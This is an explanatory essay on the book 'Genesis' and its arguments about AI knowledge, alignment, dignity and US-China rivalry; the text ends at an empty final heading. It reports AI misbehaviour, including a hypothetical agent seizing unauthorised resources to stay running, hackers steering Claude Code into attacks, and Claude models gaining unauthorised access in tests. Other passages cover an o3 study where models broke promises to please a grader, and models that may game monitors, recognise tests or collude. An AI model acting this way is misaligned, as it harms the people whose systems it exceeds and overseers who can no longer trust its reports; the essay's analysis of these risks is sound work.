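# "Genesis" by Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt: its arguments on AI, human values and control

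## How the book came to be written, 2015 to 2024

*Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* is about what advanced AI may do to human knowledge, politics and security, and how people should prepare for it. The American diplomat Henry Kissinger wrote it with two technology executives, Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. Little, Brown and Company published it on November 19, 2024, almost a year after Kissinger died at the age of 100. It was his twenty-second book and his second on AI.

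Much of the argument relies on three terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Alignment means getting an AI system to act according to human values and intentions. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI more intelligent than any human, and people fear it partly because it might improve itself. Schmidt said in PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024) that some expect the first country or company with a superintelligence to hold a monopoly on power for decades, and that he thought one would probably appear within ten years. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he and his co-authors would rather see no AGI at all than AGI without alignment.

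### The three authors

Kissinger fled Nazi Germany with his family in 1938 and returned as an American soldier. He taught at Harvard for two decades, then served Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state. His work that bears most on *Genesis* is *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, published in 1957, before he held either office. In it he examined how a revolutionary weapon changes strategy. He concluded that nobody could win an all-out nuclear war and argued for a doctrine of limited nuclear war, from which he later distanced himself.

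Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, describes how the book came to be written in his foreword, which the Czech edition of *Genesis* (2025) includes in full. Ferguson argues that Kissinger's turn to AI at 95 should not have surprised anyone. He also found a paper from January 1968 in which Kissinger proposed using computers to keep senior officials from being overwhelmed by information. A year into the Nixon administration, Kissinger tried to get such a computer for himself, but the CIA turned him down.

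Schmidt ran Google as chief executive and chairman from 2001 to 2011, according to Princeton University's *Eric Schmidt ’76 shares AI insights in McCosh 50 book launch conversation* (2024). Mundie was Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer. He also sat on President Obama's council of science advisers and co-chairs unofficial talks with China about AI, if the wiki entry *Craig Mundie* is right.

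Ferguson credits the two technologists with the book's optimism and hears Kissinger in its warnings. The book uses "we" throughout, so this is his inference, as Kissinger's biographer, about who wrote what. It fits what Schmidt told students at Princeton. When he made hopeful predictions, Kissinger would answer that "everything you're saying is inconsistent with any historical record".

### From a lecture on Go to "The Age of AI"

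Kissinger criticized Google before he turned to AI. In a 2021 TIME interview, *Henry Kissinger’s Last Crusade*, he stood by an earlier remark that the company was a threat to civilization. He did not want one organization to supply the public's information and adjust it to what the public found plausible. Schmidt invited him to Google to meet the people who worked on the algorithms. They persuaded him that the results were not chosen arbitrarily, but he still objected to a private company having the power to choose them.

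Kissinger became interested in AI through a lecture he tried to skip. Speaking in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he recalled that Schmidt, whom he did not know well, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in and listen. The speaker described a program that was about to play the champions of Go, a board game more complex than chess. The program had become better than its makers by playing enormous numbers of games against itself and adjusting after its mistakes, without having winning strategies written into it.

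This lecture almost certainly took place in 2015, as Kissinger's own account implies. TIME placed it at the 2016 meeting of Bilderberg, an annual private conference of European and American leaders, and Fortune (2023) repeated that date. But *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), Kissinger's June 2018 essay, put it three years earlier and some months before the program, AlphaGo, beat the best human players. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and that year's Bilderberg meeting did not open until June. The agenda published by Bilderberg Meetings (2016) listed "technological innovation" but not AI. For the June 2015 meeting in Austria, DW reported artificial intelligence among the organizers' topics, and The Local named both Kissinger and Schmidt among the guests. The participant list in Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Liste der Bilderberg-Teilnehmer veröffentlicht* (2015)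 includes Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind built AlphaGo.

*How the Enlightenment Ends* appeared in The Atlantic more than four years before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. In it, Kissinger admitted that he had no technical competence. He feared that AI would misinterpret instructions because it lacked context, and gave the example of Tay, a chatbot meant to talk like a friendly 19-year-old, which produced racist and sexist remarks instead. He also thought AI could change how people think even when it did exactly what they wanted. Go players had looked to the game for lessons they could use elsewhere in life, but the machine played only to win. Finally, he worried that AI would reach correct conclusions without being able to explain them, and this concern grew into *Genesis*.

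Kissinger argued that the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas, which a new technology, the printing press, then spread. He thought the present age had reversed that order by producing "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy". He wanted a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to start developing one. Congress soon set up a commission on AI, chaired by Schmidt, but its subject was national security.

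The contrast simplifies the history. By Kissinger's own account, the printing press arrived in the fifteenth century and only gradually let empirical inquiry displace religious doctrine, so then too the technology came first and the philosophy followed a couple of centuries later. This weakens the claim that the present is unprecedented, but it may strengthen the practical worry, because Kissinger did not think anyone would have two centuries this time. The essay's claim that AI "establishes its own objectives" is also technically weak, because people gave AlphaGo its objective and it found ways of reaching it.

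After the lecture, Schmidt organized seminars of four or five people who met every three or four weeks. Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at MIT, joined when Kissinger and Schmidt wanted to put their ideas on paper. In 2019 the three wrote an article for The Atlantic that compared the coming change to the shift from the medieval world to the modern one (quoted in the blog post *The Synthesizers in Charge*, 2019). They then met every Sunday afternoon for a year and produced *The Age of AI*, published in 2021.

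Their favorite example in that book was halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found by having a computer search a library of chemical compounds. When Schmidt told the story at the Council on Foreign Relations as a triumph, Kissinger broke in to add that the scientists knew the drug worked but did not know why. The book's proposals were modest: a national group of leading figures to study the problem, companies that examine the implications of their own discoveries, and talks with rival powers, above all about weapons that might launch themselves. A critical review in The Nation noted that the book also emphasized GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

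### The last two years

Kissinger kept learning about AI from leading figures in the field. Schmidt introduced him to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and both became his friends. In *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book* (2025), the lawyer Ralph Losey retells a story from a talk Schmidt gave at the Nixon Library that March. Amodei invited Kissinger to try one of his company's models with any request he liked, and Kissinger asked it to design a new religion that would spread rapidly in the present age. The model produced a detailed plan, which Schmidt believed made Kissinger grasp for the first time how powerful the technology was.

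In May 2023 Kissinger likened his work on AI to his early career, telling CBS, "I am now trying to do what I did with respect to nuclear weapons." That October, less than seven weeks before his death, he and Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of international relations, published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs (Kissinger and Allison, 2023). The essay drew on two years of conversations with technology leaders. It started from the premise that the United States and the Soviet Union had found common interests even during their arms race, such as keeping the bomb away from other states and from terrorists.

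Kissinger and Allison did not think AI agreements could copy the nuclear treaties. Governments had led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Inspectors could count warheads but cannot count ideas or software. Arms control also took decades, and they thought restraints on AI had to come before states built the technology into their defenses. They dismissed proposals for a pause, a ban or a global regulator as similar to nuclear-era schemes that failed because they asked great powers to give up sovereignty. They instead proposed a private conversation between Presidents Biden and Xi, followed by an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists and eventually an international agency like the one for atomic energy. According to the Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025), Kissinger was himself trying to start such talks at the age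 of 100.

Kissinger was writing *Genesis* in the same months. Schmidt said at the Nixon Library that Kissinger led the writing and editing and finished the last chapter the week before he died on November 29, 2023. The Washington Times reported that Schmidt and Mundie finished the manuscript after his death, at his dying request. Both accounts can be true if Kissinger completed a draft of the last chapter and the other two then finished the book. The memorial note at the front of *Genesis* supports this, since his co-authors write there that he worked on the book to the end and that they carried the project through at his request.

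They had about eight months. Ferguson dated his foreword July 2024, and Publishers Weekly reviewed the book on August 9 (*Genesis*, 2024). The title page also credits Eleanor Runde, as "with Eleanor Runde", and Smith names her as the editor in a review titled *Genesis*. Nobody has said publicly how much of the prose is hers or how much of it Kissinger saw in its final form.

### The plan of the book

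The table of contents in Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt's *Genesis* (2024) has eight chapters in three parts, all with titles that recall the Bible.

| Part | Chapters | Starts on page |
|---|---|---|
| In the Beginning | Discovery; The Brain; Reality | 9 |
| The Four Branches | Politics; Security; Prosperity; Science | 81 |
| The Tree of Life | Strategy | 183 |

"In the Beginning" describes how people have come to know the world and how AI may come to know it differently. Much of it is about polymaths, the rare people who master many fields, because the authors expect AI to put a polymath's range within everyone's reach. "The Four Branches" applies the argument to government, war, wealth and research, where the authors see reasons for both hope and alarm. In the chapter on prosperity, they say AI could create a new minimum standard of human wealth, but they also worry that many people will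 become passive consumers of what AI makes.

In "The Tree of Life", a thirty-page chapter, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt reduce the choice to one question: will people become more like the machines, or "will they become more like us?" They prefer that the machines become more like people, which is why alignment matters so much to them.

In his 2018 essay, Kissinger wondered whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, faced with a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. *Genesis* also draws on the Spanish conquest, in a chapter that opens with the Aztecs, as Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) recounts. Their emperor received the Spanish newcomers, took their advice, became their hostage and lost his empire. Many historians now doubt that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods, but the book's point that a ruler can lose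 control by accepting help doesn't depend on that story.

### Answers without explanations

The book's arguments about politics and strategy rest on a claim about knowledge. Hachette Australia, the publisher, writes on its page for *Genesis* that AI "intermediates between humans and reality". People will increasingly learn about the world from a machine's output, without the reasons behind it. The authors call this "information without explanation", a phrase that the reviewer for the New York Journal of Books picked out. Kissinger had long made a similar complaint about Google, though Google's engineers could at least tell him how they chose what people saw.

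Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had worked out the reasoning in February 2023, in The Wall Street Journal's *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*. Enlightenment science, they wrote, advanced gradually, "with each step testable and teachable", so anyone with enough patience could follow the route to a conclusion. Developers train ChatGPT on a vast quantity of text to predict the next word, and in training it forms internal representations that nobody designed. It answers fluently within seconds, but not even its developers can trace exactly what produced an answer, so knowledge grows without a matching growth in understanding.

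The argument then turns political. A person who cannot follow the reasoning behind an answer can accept or reject it, but cannot really argue with it. If the answers are usually good, rejecting them starts to look foolish, and people already tend to trust automated systems too much, a habit researchers call automation bias. *Genesis* sees a kind of faith in trusting a source that is nearly always right but never gives its reasons. It warns that AI could bring back a "premodern acceptance of unexplained authority", which it calls a dark enlightenment. The 2023 essay made a harsher comparison, to the ideologies that held whole populations in obedience in the twentieth century. It also warned that power would gather around the few people and institutions in control of the best machines.

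This argument is much stronger for questions whose answers can't be tested, such as whether a rival's offer is sincere or what a country should value. Kissinger spent his life on such questions, where people have to judge an answer mostly by the reasons for it. The argument is weaker when an answer can be tested. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts on the body, but they could see whether patients got better. Researchers can likewise test halicin without understanding how the computer picked it out.

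For the 2023 essay, the three men asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology. One title was real but had the wrong date, and the other five were plausible inventions. Because Kissinger was one of the three, they could easily spot the errors. They recommended that everyone else practice questioning a model's answers and decide early which questions people should keep for themselves.

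## Making AI share human values and keeping people in control

"Genesis" asks in its last chapter whether people will become more like the machines or the machines more like people. Both could happen at once, which Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt call coevolution. Biologists use the word for species that change to fit each other, as some hummingbirds' long beaks match the deep flowers they feed from. "Genesis" applies it to people and AI, and includes changes to the human body.

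### The case against redesigning people

Genesis considers brain implants, which connect a person's neural signals directly to a computer, and genetic changes that parents would pass on, creating a line of people designed to work with AI. Its main objections are to the genetic changes. In passages that The Washington Times quotes, it warns that humanity could split into "multiple lines, some infinitely more powerful than others". If AI were responsible for the added mental capacity, people might also come to rely on a "foreign" intelligence in both body and mind. On page 190, which Losey quotes, the book adds that an upgrade could become a limitation, and it calls extreme self-redesign "generally undesirable".

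The danger of a split applies only to inherited changes, since an implant dies with its owner. The worry about a foreign intelligence applies far more widely than Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt intend, because someone who leaves every decision to a well-behaved AI model depends on it too. A better distinction is whether people can reverse the change, since they can stop using a product but can't return the genes they inherited. Genetic redesign may also come too slowly to help. A child with edited genes needs about twenty years to grow up, and Schmidt expected superintelligence within ten. The blogger Peter McCluskey makes a similar complaint in his *Book review* of *Genesis*. He thinks the book's cautious optimism about brain implants comes from overrating the implants or underrating the speed of AI.

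Genesis leaves open the possibility of eventual coevolution. On page 205 it encourages "inclusive coexistence with AI", in which people and AI live alongside each other without merging, and it warns only against coevolution that is reckless and premature. Elsewhere it describes coevolution as a longer-term project in which people can't count on keeping control at every step. Coexistence seems to be a way to gain time, which Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt want people to use to make the machines more like us "while we are able".

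### Rules, feedback and doxa

Making a machine more like us means giving it human values, and nobody has a complete list of them. According to the blog summary *Strategy (Ch.8)* (2026), *Genesis* begins with explicit rules that developers write. Such rules cover only the cases their writers foresaw. For example, "Never give out a patient's records" protects privacy, but it would also keep those records from doctors treating the patient unconscious at a hospital in another city.

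Training on human feedback avoids this problem. People compare pairs of a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The raters only need to recognize a good answer, not define one. But the first model learns to produce whatever scores well, which can include answers that only look right to a tired rater.

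To cover what rules and ratings both miss, *Genesis* turns to doxa, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the unwritten assumptions and habits that guide a society. Developers couldn't write doxa into code, but a model might pick it up by observing how people behave, much as language models learned grammar without being taught the rules. A model that learns this way can also pick up bad behavior. Tay, the chatbot in Kissinger's 2018 essay, picked up racist remarks from the people who talked to it. Bourdieu also used the term critically, to mean everything people take for granted, including the arrangements that keep some of them subordinate. For example, a model that absorbed the doxa of an American office in 1955 would have learned to expect women to take the notes.

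The summary describes a pyramid of guidance, with international agreements at the top, then national laws, then local customs and everyday behavior. This fits a passage in The Washington Times in which Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt write that machines would have to learn different rules for each country and ideally for each user, "within baseline constraints".

An Italian couple visiting California might ask an AI model to draft a contract with a surrogate mother. California's courts enforce such contracts. Italy banned surrogacy in 2004, and in October 2024 it extended the ban to citizens who arrange it abroad. A written rule against helping with crimes can't be applied here until someone decides which jurisdiction's law applies. Human feedback would depend on the raters, since people in Los Angeles and people in Rome might well score the same draft differently. The company that hires the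 raters would in effect choose between Californian and Italian law. A model that learned from observation would be exposed to both Italians who condemn surrogacy and Italians who travel abroad for it, and would have to copy either what people approve of or what they do.

The layers don't help much either. No treaty settles the matter, so it falls to national laws, which conflict. Perhaps the most sensible response is to tell the couple that the contract is valid in California but could get them prosecuted at home. But that answer reflects a belief that adults should decide such things with full information, which some cultures hold more strongly than others.

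### Where the authors stop short

Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt write that "no single culture should expect to dictate to another" the morality of the AI that the other relies on. They don't think good and evil are self-evident, and they expect the technical problems to seem small compared with choosing a moral code. Yet someone has to choose the baseline constraints. Nearly every government would accept a ban on helping people make biological weapons, but a baseline on free speech or women's rights would not have that support, so somebody would have to impose it or leave it out.

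The authors also doubt that a machine that understood human values perfectly would act on them. A con artist understands his victims very well and still cheats them. Training an AI to understand people and then "sitting back and hoping that it respects us" seems to them neither safe nor likely to work.

This is why Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt would prefer no AGI to a misaligned one. The preference makes sense if waiting is the easier mistake to undo. People who wait lose some years of cures and wealth but can still build AGI later, whereas they may not get a second attempt after building a misaligned one. To act on the preference, though, people would need a way to enforce it and a test for whether alignment has succeeded. *Genesis* supplies neither, and Kissinger had dismissed proposals for a pause or a ban a year before the book came out.

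In an ABC interview a month after publication, Schmidt came closer to a practical rule, saying that when a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Fortune, 2024). Fortune added that people would have to make sure the AI couldn't resist. The point at which a system can improve itself is hard to recognize if it arrives gradually. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed among his complaints that its Claude models now "lead" 26% of AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, the company's head, considered this ordinary business, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

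### Dignity

The more machines resemble people, the harder it becomes to say what people should keep for themselves. "Genesis" bases its answer on dignity as the philosopher Immanuel Kant understood it. Kant held that people have a worth beyond any price because they can freely choose to do what is right, and that nobody may use them merely as a means. "Genesis" concludes that people must retain "the power of conscious choice" (p. 207). Losey paraphrases Schmidt as saying that once people are no longer the smartest beings on Earth, they should control their masters better than dogs control us.

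This gives people a reason to object to a machine that makes all their decisions, even if it is kind and competent. But it doesn't identify which decisions matter. For example, millions of drivers let software choose their route to work without seeming to lose any dignity.

*Genesis* also asks whether an AI could have dignity as the book defines it, and answers "Likely not" in a passage that McCluskey quotes. It says AIs are not born and do not die, do not feel insecurity or fear, and lack the inclinations and individuality that would make good or evil their own. Philosophically, the book would treat them "like literary characters". McCluskey finds this confused, and blames "half-assed morality" and a poor grasp of where AI is going.

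He doesn't develop the objection, but Kant's work supports the first half of it. Kant based dignity on the capacity to act on moral principles, and he attributed it to every rational being, human or not. Birth, death and fear play no part in his test. If an AI could recognize a moral reason and freely act on it, Kant would have to count that in its favor. The comparison with literary characters partly fits present models, since a model can write a moving plea for its life without anyone being afraid, just as a novelist can write one for a character. The comparison helps less with systems that act, because a character like Hamlet can't do things such as spend a company's money.

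Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt are less certain than that "likely not" suggests. On page 205 they allow that an AI with enough faculties might become a being of dignity, or might belong to a separate category that deserves its own equal standard of treatment.

### Mundie's AI adjudicator

Mundie has since tried to turn the idea of layered norms into a working component, which he set out in September 2025 with the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, in Friedman's *The one danger that should unite the US and China*. Every AI product would contain an independent "trust adjudicator" that would examine each action before it took place, whether a person or the machine had initiated it. The adjudicator would check the action against the written laws of the country where the product was running or, if no law applied, against doxa, and would block any action that failed.

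Friedman's example of a product that needs this is a Chinese-made artificial hip that keeps learning about its wearer's body. If the wearer were American, the adjudicator would let the hip adjust the wearer's stride but would stop it from sending data to Beijing if American law forbade the transfer.

Legislatures would write the first set of norms, so neither China nor the United States would have to adopt the other's laws. The adjudicator would allow the surrogacy contract in Los Angeles and block it in Rome, even if the couple flew home halfway through the negotiations. Friedman's examples, such as theft, murder and fraud, are easy because every country forbids them. But some countries also forbid criticism of the government, and there the adjudicator would block such criticism more thoroughly than any police force could. It would also have to decide within moments what a law means, which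 can take courts years.

Nobody has clearly settled who would write the second set. In *Genesis*, doxa belongs to a particular society. Friedman uses the word for universal principles such as honesty and fairness. He traces it to the ancient Greek philosophers, though Plato used it for opinion as opposed to knowledge. Universal principles are too general to resolve the cases on which countries differ. More of those cases could be resolved with local principles, but somebody would have to choose whose habits to record.

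Mundie and some colleagues started by training a language model on 200 fables from two countries. Mundie told Friedman that this small experiment showed promise, but the column gives no results. Fables are also a mixed guide to honesty. An early biographer made up the story Friedman cites, George Washington's confession about the cherry tree, and many folk heroes, such as Br'er Rabbit and Reynard the Fox, win by lying.

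The adjudicator would need checking too. Mundie thinks only AI is fast enough to regulate AI, so the adjudicator would also be an AI, and developers would have to align it by the same imperfect methods. A separate adjudicator still helps because it has one narrow job and can stop a harmful action whatever led the main model to attempt it. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, could run it without the adjudicator. The main model might also learn what the adjudicator lets through.

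The Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026) reports that Mundie and Friedman discussed the idea at Stanford on January 20, 2026, and that the university had by then started a research initiative on trust in AI across several departments.

### Schmidt's warning, and a real case

Schmidt's follow-up, *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, is more about control than values. TIME published it in November 2025, two years after Kissinger's death. Schmidt argues that three advances arrived within months of one another and made each other more dangerous. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, work through problems step by step, but the training that teaches them to do so can also teach them to game their objectives. Agents, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October, carry out plans on a computer. Open-weight models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's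 R1 in January 2025, spread these abilities to people no developer can supervise.

He gives the example of a business owner who leaves an AI agent running overnight to optimize a supply chain. The agent reasons that it has to keep running to finish the task and that it needs more computing power. By morning it has taken far more company resources than the owner authorized. Staying on and having more resources help with almost any task, so an agent could do this without hating anyone or wanting power for its own sake.

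Schmidt's real example was a cyberattack in which hackers manipulated Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, into attacking dozens of targets with little human help. The attack involved reasoning and agents but not the third advance, open weights, since Claude's weights are not public. It still supports his point about open weights, because Anthropic, in which Schmidt discloses an investment, noticed and disrupted the campaign. Nobody would be in a position to do that if the attackers ran the model on their own machines.

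Incidents closer to the supply-chain story came to light in 2026. On July 30, Anthropic reported three in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had let them reach the internet. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by another Claude model, which testers had given internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task. That willingness, as Anthropic describes it, is what Schmidt had imagined in his agent, but these were hacking tests with the safeguards off, so they don't show what would happen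 in an ordinary office.

### Testing whether understanding brings respect

The book's claim that understanding doesn't guarantee respect is hard to test, because a model that shares its developers' aims and a model that pursues only a high score behave identically as long as good behavior earns the score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the automated grader that scores the model rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. In the other set, these preferences are swapped.

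Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows the share of trials in which each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

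The late version was honest or dishonest depending on which it expected to benefit it more. In one transcript, it recalled that the leaders treat any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that the grader would only run the code, so it made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose that transcript because it was striking, but a second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

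Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training, while behavior in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little. The growth was small or uncertain on some evaluations.

This is good but limited evidence for the claim in *Genesis*, because the versions of o3 had no safety training, the beliefs were artificial, and the tests covered a narrow range of mostly coding tasks. The result also matters for Mundie's proposal, because the researchers count a monitor that watches a model in use as a kind of grader. A model like the late version would learn to satisfy the adjudicator, and could be relied on to behave well only in the cases the adjudicator covered.

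Developers have to judge the same problem in the models they use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that pervades its behavior and that no one has discovered. Two of the four arguments for this claim conclude only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can together make a strong case if they don't share a weakness. But Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and a model that behaved well only when tested could undermine more than one of the arguments.

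The independent evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so their assessment will become less reassuring as the models improve.

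## Rivalry between states and proposals for joint control

A developer that doubts its model is safe can slow down until it knows more, unless it expects a rival to carry on. Chapter 5 of *Genesis*, on security, discusses this problem between states. *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie wrote for Foreign Affairs in November 2024, covers much of the same material.

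### Why each side would hurry

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expect AI to create an extreme security dilemma, in which each state's attempt to protect itself makes the others less safe, so all of them escalate. Whoever first had a superintelligence would probably want to stop anyone else from getting one. Rivals would expect this and fear that there is "no such thing as second place", so every government near the front would put speed and secrecy ahead of safety.

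Suppose two states, A and B, can each build a superintelligence carefully or in a rush. Careful work takes longer, so a rushed project will finish before a careful one. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome would be for A. B's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 10 | 0 |
| A rushes | 8 | 4 |

State A most prefers that both states be cautious. Winning by rushing alone is slightly worse for A, because it might lose control of what it built in a hurry. If both rush, either might win, but disaster is more likely. If only state B rushes, A ends up at B's mercy.

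Neither state in this example wants a race, but they may have one anyway. If *p* is the probability that B is careful, caution is worth 10*p* to A on average, while rushing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 4*p*. Caution is better only if *p* is above two thirds, so a state that is 60% sure of its rival's restraint would rush.

Trust stops helping if A would rather win alone than share. If the value of winning alone rises from 8 to 12, rushing is worth 4 + 8*p*, which is more than 10*p* even when A is certain that B is careful. Only a penalty for rushing or a reward for restraint could then change A's mind. Much of the disagreement about the United States and China is over whether 8 or 12 is closer to how their leaders value winning alone.

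Schmidt gave a reason to expect the higher number when he discussed *Genesis* with Graham Allison at Harvard on November 18, 2024, the day before the book came out. In Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), he calls the contest a race in which a lead of a few months "can get amplified by the change in slope". For example, if AI took over AI research and made it ten times faster, a country that got there six months early would make five years of progress at the old pace before its rival reached the same stage. Allison warned that a country afraid of falling behind for good might attack first. The lead would shrink, though, if the rival could steal or copy the leader's work.

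### Secrecy and sabotage

Neither state can observe *p* directly, and Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie think both will estimate it badly. Developers already train the largest models on secure networks disconnected from the rest of the internet, and some executives expect the work to move into bunkers with their own nuclear reactors. Companies and governments may stop publishing research or publish misleading research. Even if a rival were open about its work, its position would be hard to judge, because a larger model isn't always better and a sudden breakthrough could let the trailing state take the lead.

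*Genesis* cites a precedent from 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had suddenly stopped publishing papers on atomic fission. He correctly inferred that the United States was building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. The story is also a warning against secrecy, because the silence revealed the project. A company that stops publishing its AI research may likewise convince rivals that it is close to a breakthrough, whether or not it is.

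A state could also use AI to hold a rival back. The 2024 essay compares this to Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that may have ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet changed the speed of the machines while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so engineers looked for faults in the equipment. An AI agent could hide its sabotage just as well, or flood the rival's media with false stories that turn the public against AI. Leaders who know this have reason to suspect an enemy behind every failed training run and every protest. However, Stuxnet only delayed Iran, which replaced the broken centrifuges and kept enriching uranium.

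The contest might not stay between states. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie note that the sovereign state is only a few centuries old. Companies that own the best models could form alliances and take over some of the work of governments, with networks of users in place of territory. Or open models could spread so widely that small groups could provide for and defend themselves, and religion might come to matter more than citizenship. These outcomes are unlikely to happen together, because the first requires a few companies to keep control of AI and the second requires it to spread. Governments still have considerable power over companies, and Washington decides which American chips Chinese firms may buy. They have much less control over models that anyone can download, and a treaty between two governments would not give them more.

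### AI as mediator and counterweight

The book's most contestable claim is that AI itself could keep the peace. In passages Losey quotes from pages 120 to 136, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt expect several superior intelligences rather than a single supreme one. These could act as "countervailing forces" and might keep the world in balance better than people can. They conclude that some risks of AI "can be managed successfully only by AI itself".

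Kissinger had studied the balance of power between states since his doctoral thesis on Castlereagh and Metternich, the British and Austrian statesmen who helped build one in Europe after Napoleon. *Genesis* argues that the traditional ways of keeping such a balance demand perfection from people, and that relying on these methods may be riskier than relying on AI. The 2024 essay adds that AI could plan further ahead than people and find settlements they would miss. Both texts predict that people will accept an impartial machine in matters of security, as a divorcing couple accepts a mediator.

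A mediator can't impose a settlement. The parties choose the mediator, listen to a proposal and can turn it down. An AI that suggested where to draw a border would leave the decision with people, which fits the book's emphasis on conscious human choice. An AI that kept the balance by disabling one side's weapons would both decide the outcome and enforce it. People might choose to set it up, but they would not make the choices that followed. States would also have to agree on whose AI to use, and China would be unlikely to accept a mediator trained in San Francisco.

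People can delegate some decisions to software and still exercise conscious choice. A government can decide in advance to let software block malicious code without asking anyone, while people still set the limits and can review the results. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expect AI to make cyber defenses like this fast enough to match attacks. It would be much harder to set limits in advance for a contest between superintelligences, because people might not understand what the systems were doing.

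The essay itself gives reasons for doubt. It warns that if AI became a practically independent political and military force, the old balance of power would give way to an "uncharted disequilibrium". It adds that wars have ended when one side could no longer bear the pain, which a machine doesn't feel. It suggests that a chess program that had never been told how the game ends could play on to the last pawn. The machines might also collude, since nothing guarantees that they would compete with one another instead of with us.

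*Genesis* calls for putting AI to work on security before new threats spread. People would then have to trust the AI when they had the least evidence that it was aligned, which is also a problem with Mundie's AI adjudicator.

### A licensing body or a US-China protocol

*Genesis* also considers two ways for governments to jointly control AI. Mitchell Reiss, a former American diplomat who specialized in nuclear proliferation, describes both in his review *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI* (2025) and expresses doubts about them.

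One proposal is an organization above states that would license AI production facilities, refine datasets and regulate how AI systems operate. It resembles the global regulators that Kissinger and Allison had dismissed a year earlier. Reiss asks how the organization would make members comply and punish those that didn't. He also asks whether a member would automatically receive the benefits of AI if it meant to use them to suppress dissent.

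The other is a protocol under which the United States and China would manage the dangers jointly. Reiss notes that the two countries are rivals in many fields and that Washington is trying to slow China down by denying it the most advanced chips. He doubts that other states would accept a subordinate position forever, even if the two countries reached an agreement.

The history of nuclear weapons partly counters his argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five nuclear powers, and nearly every other state, including many dictatorships, has accepted the lower status of a state without nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. But North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006, which supports his worry about enforcement. The bargain would also be harder to copy for AI, because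 a state can have a nuclear power station without having a bomb, whereas the same AI model may be able to design both medicines and weapons.

At Harvard, Schmidt and Allison looked for narrower agreements. According to Russia Matters, they thought Washington and Beijing could agree to keep people in control of decisions to use weapons and to strictly control AI that improves itself. They called automatic weapons the most obvious thing to restrict, but they also wanted countries to rebuild their defenses around autonomous systems, as Ukraine had begun to do with drones. Those aims are compatible only if a person still decides when to fire. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, which gives armies a strong reason to let the drone fire on its own.

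### Sabotage as a deterrent

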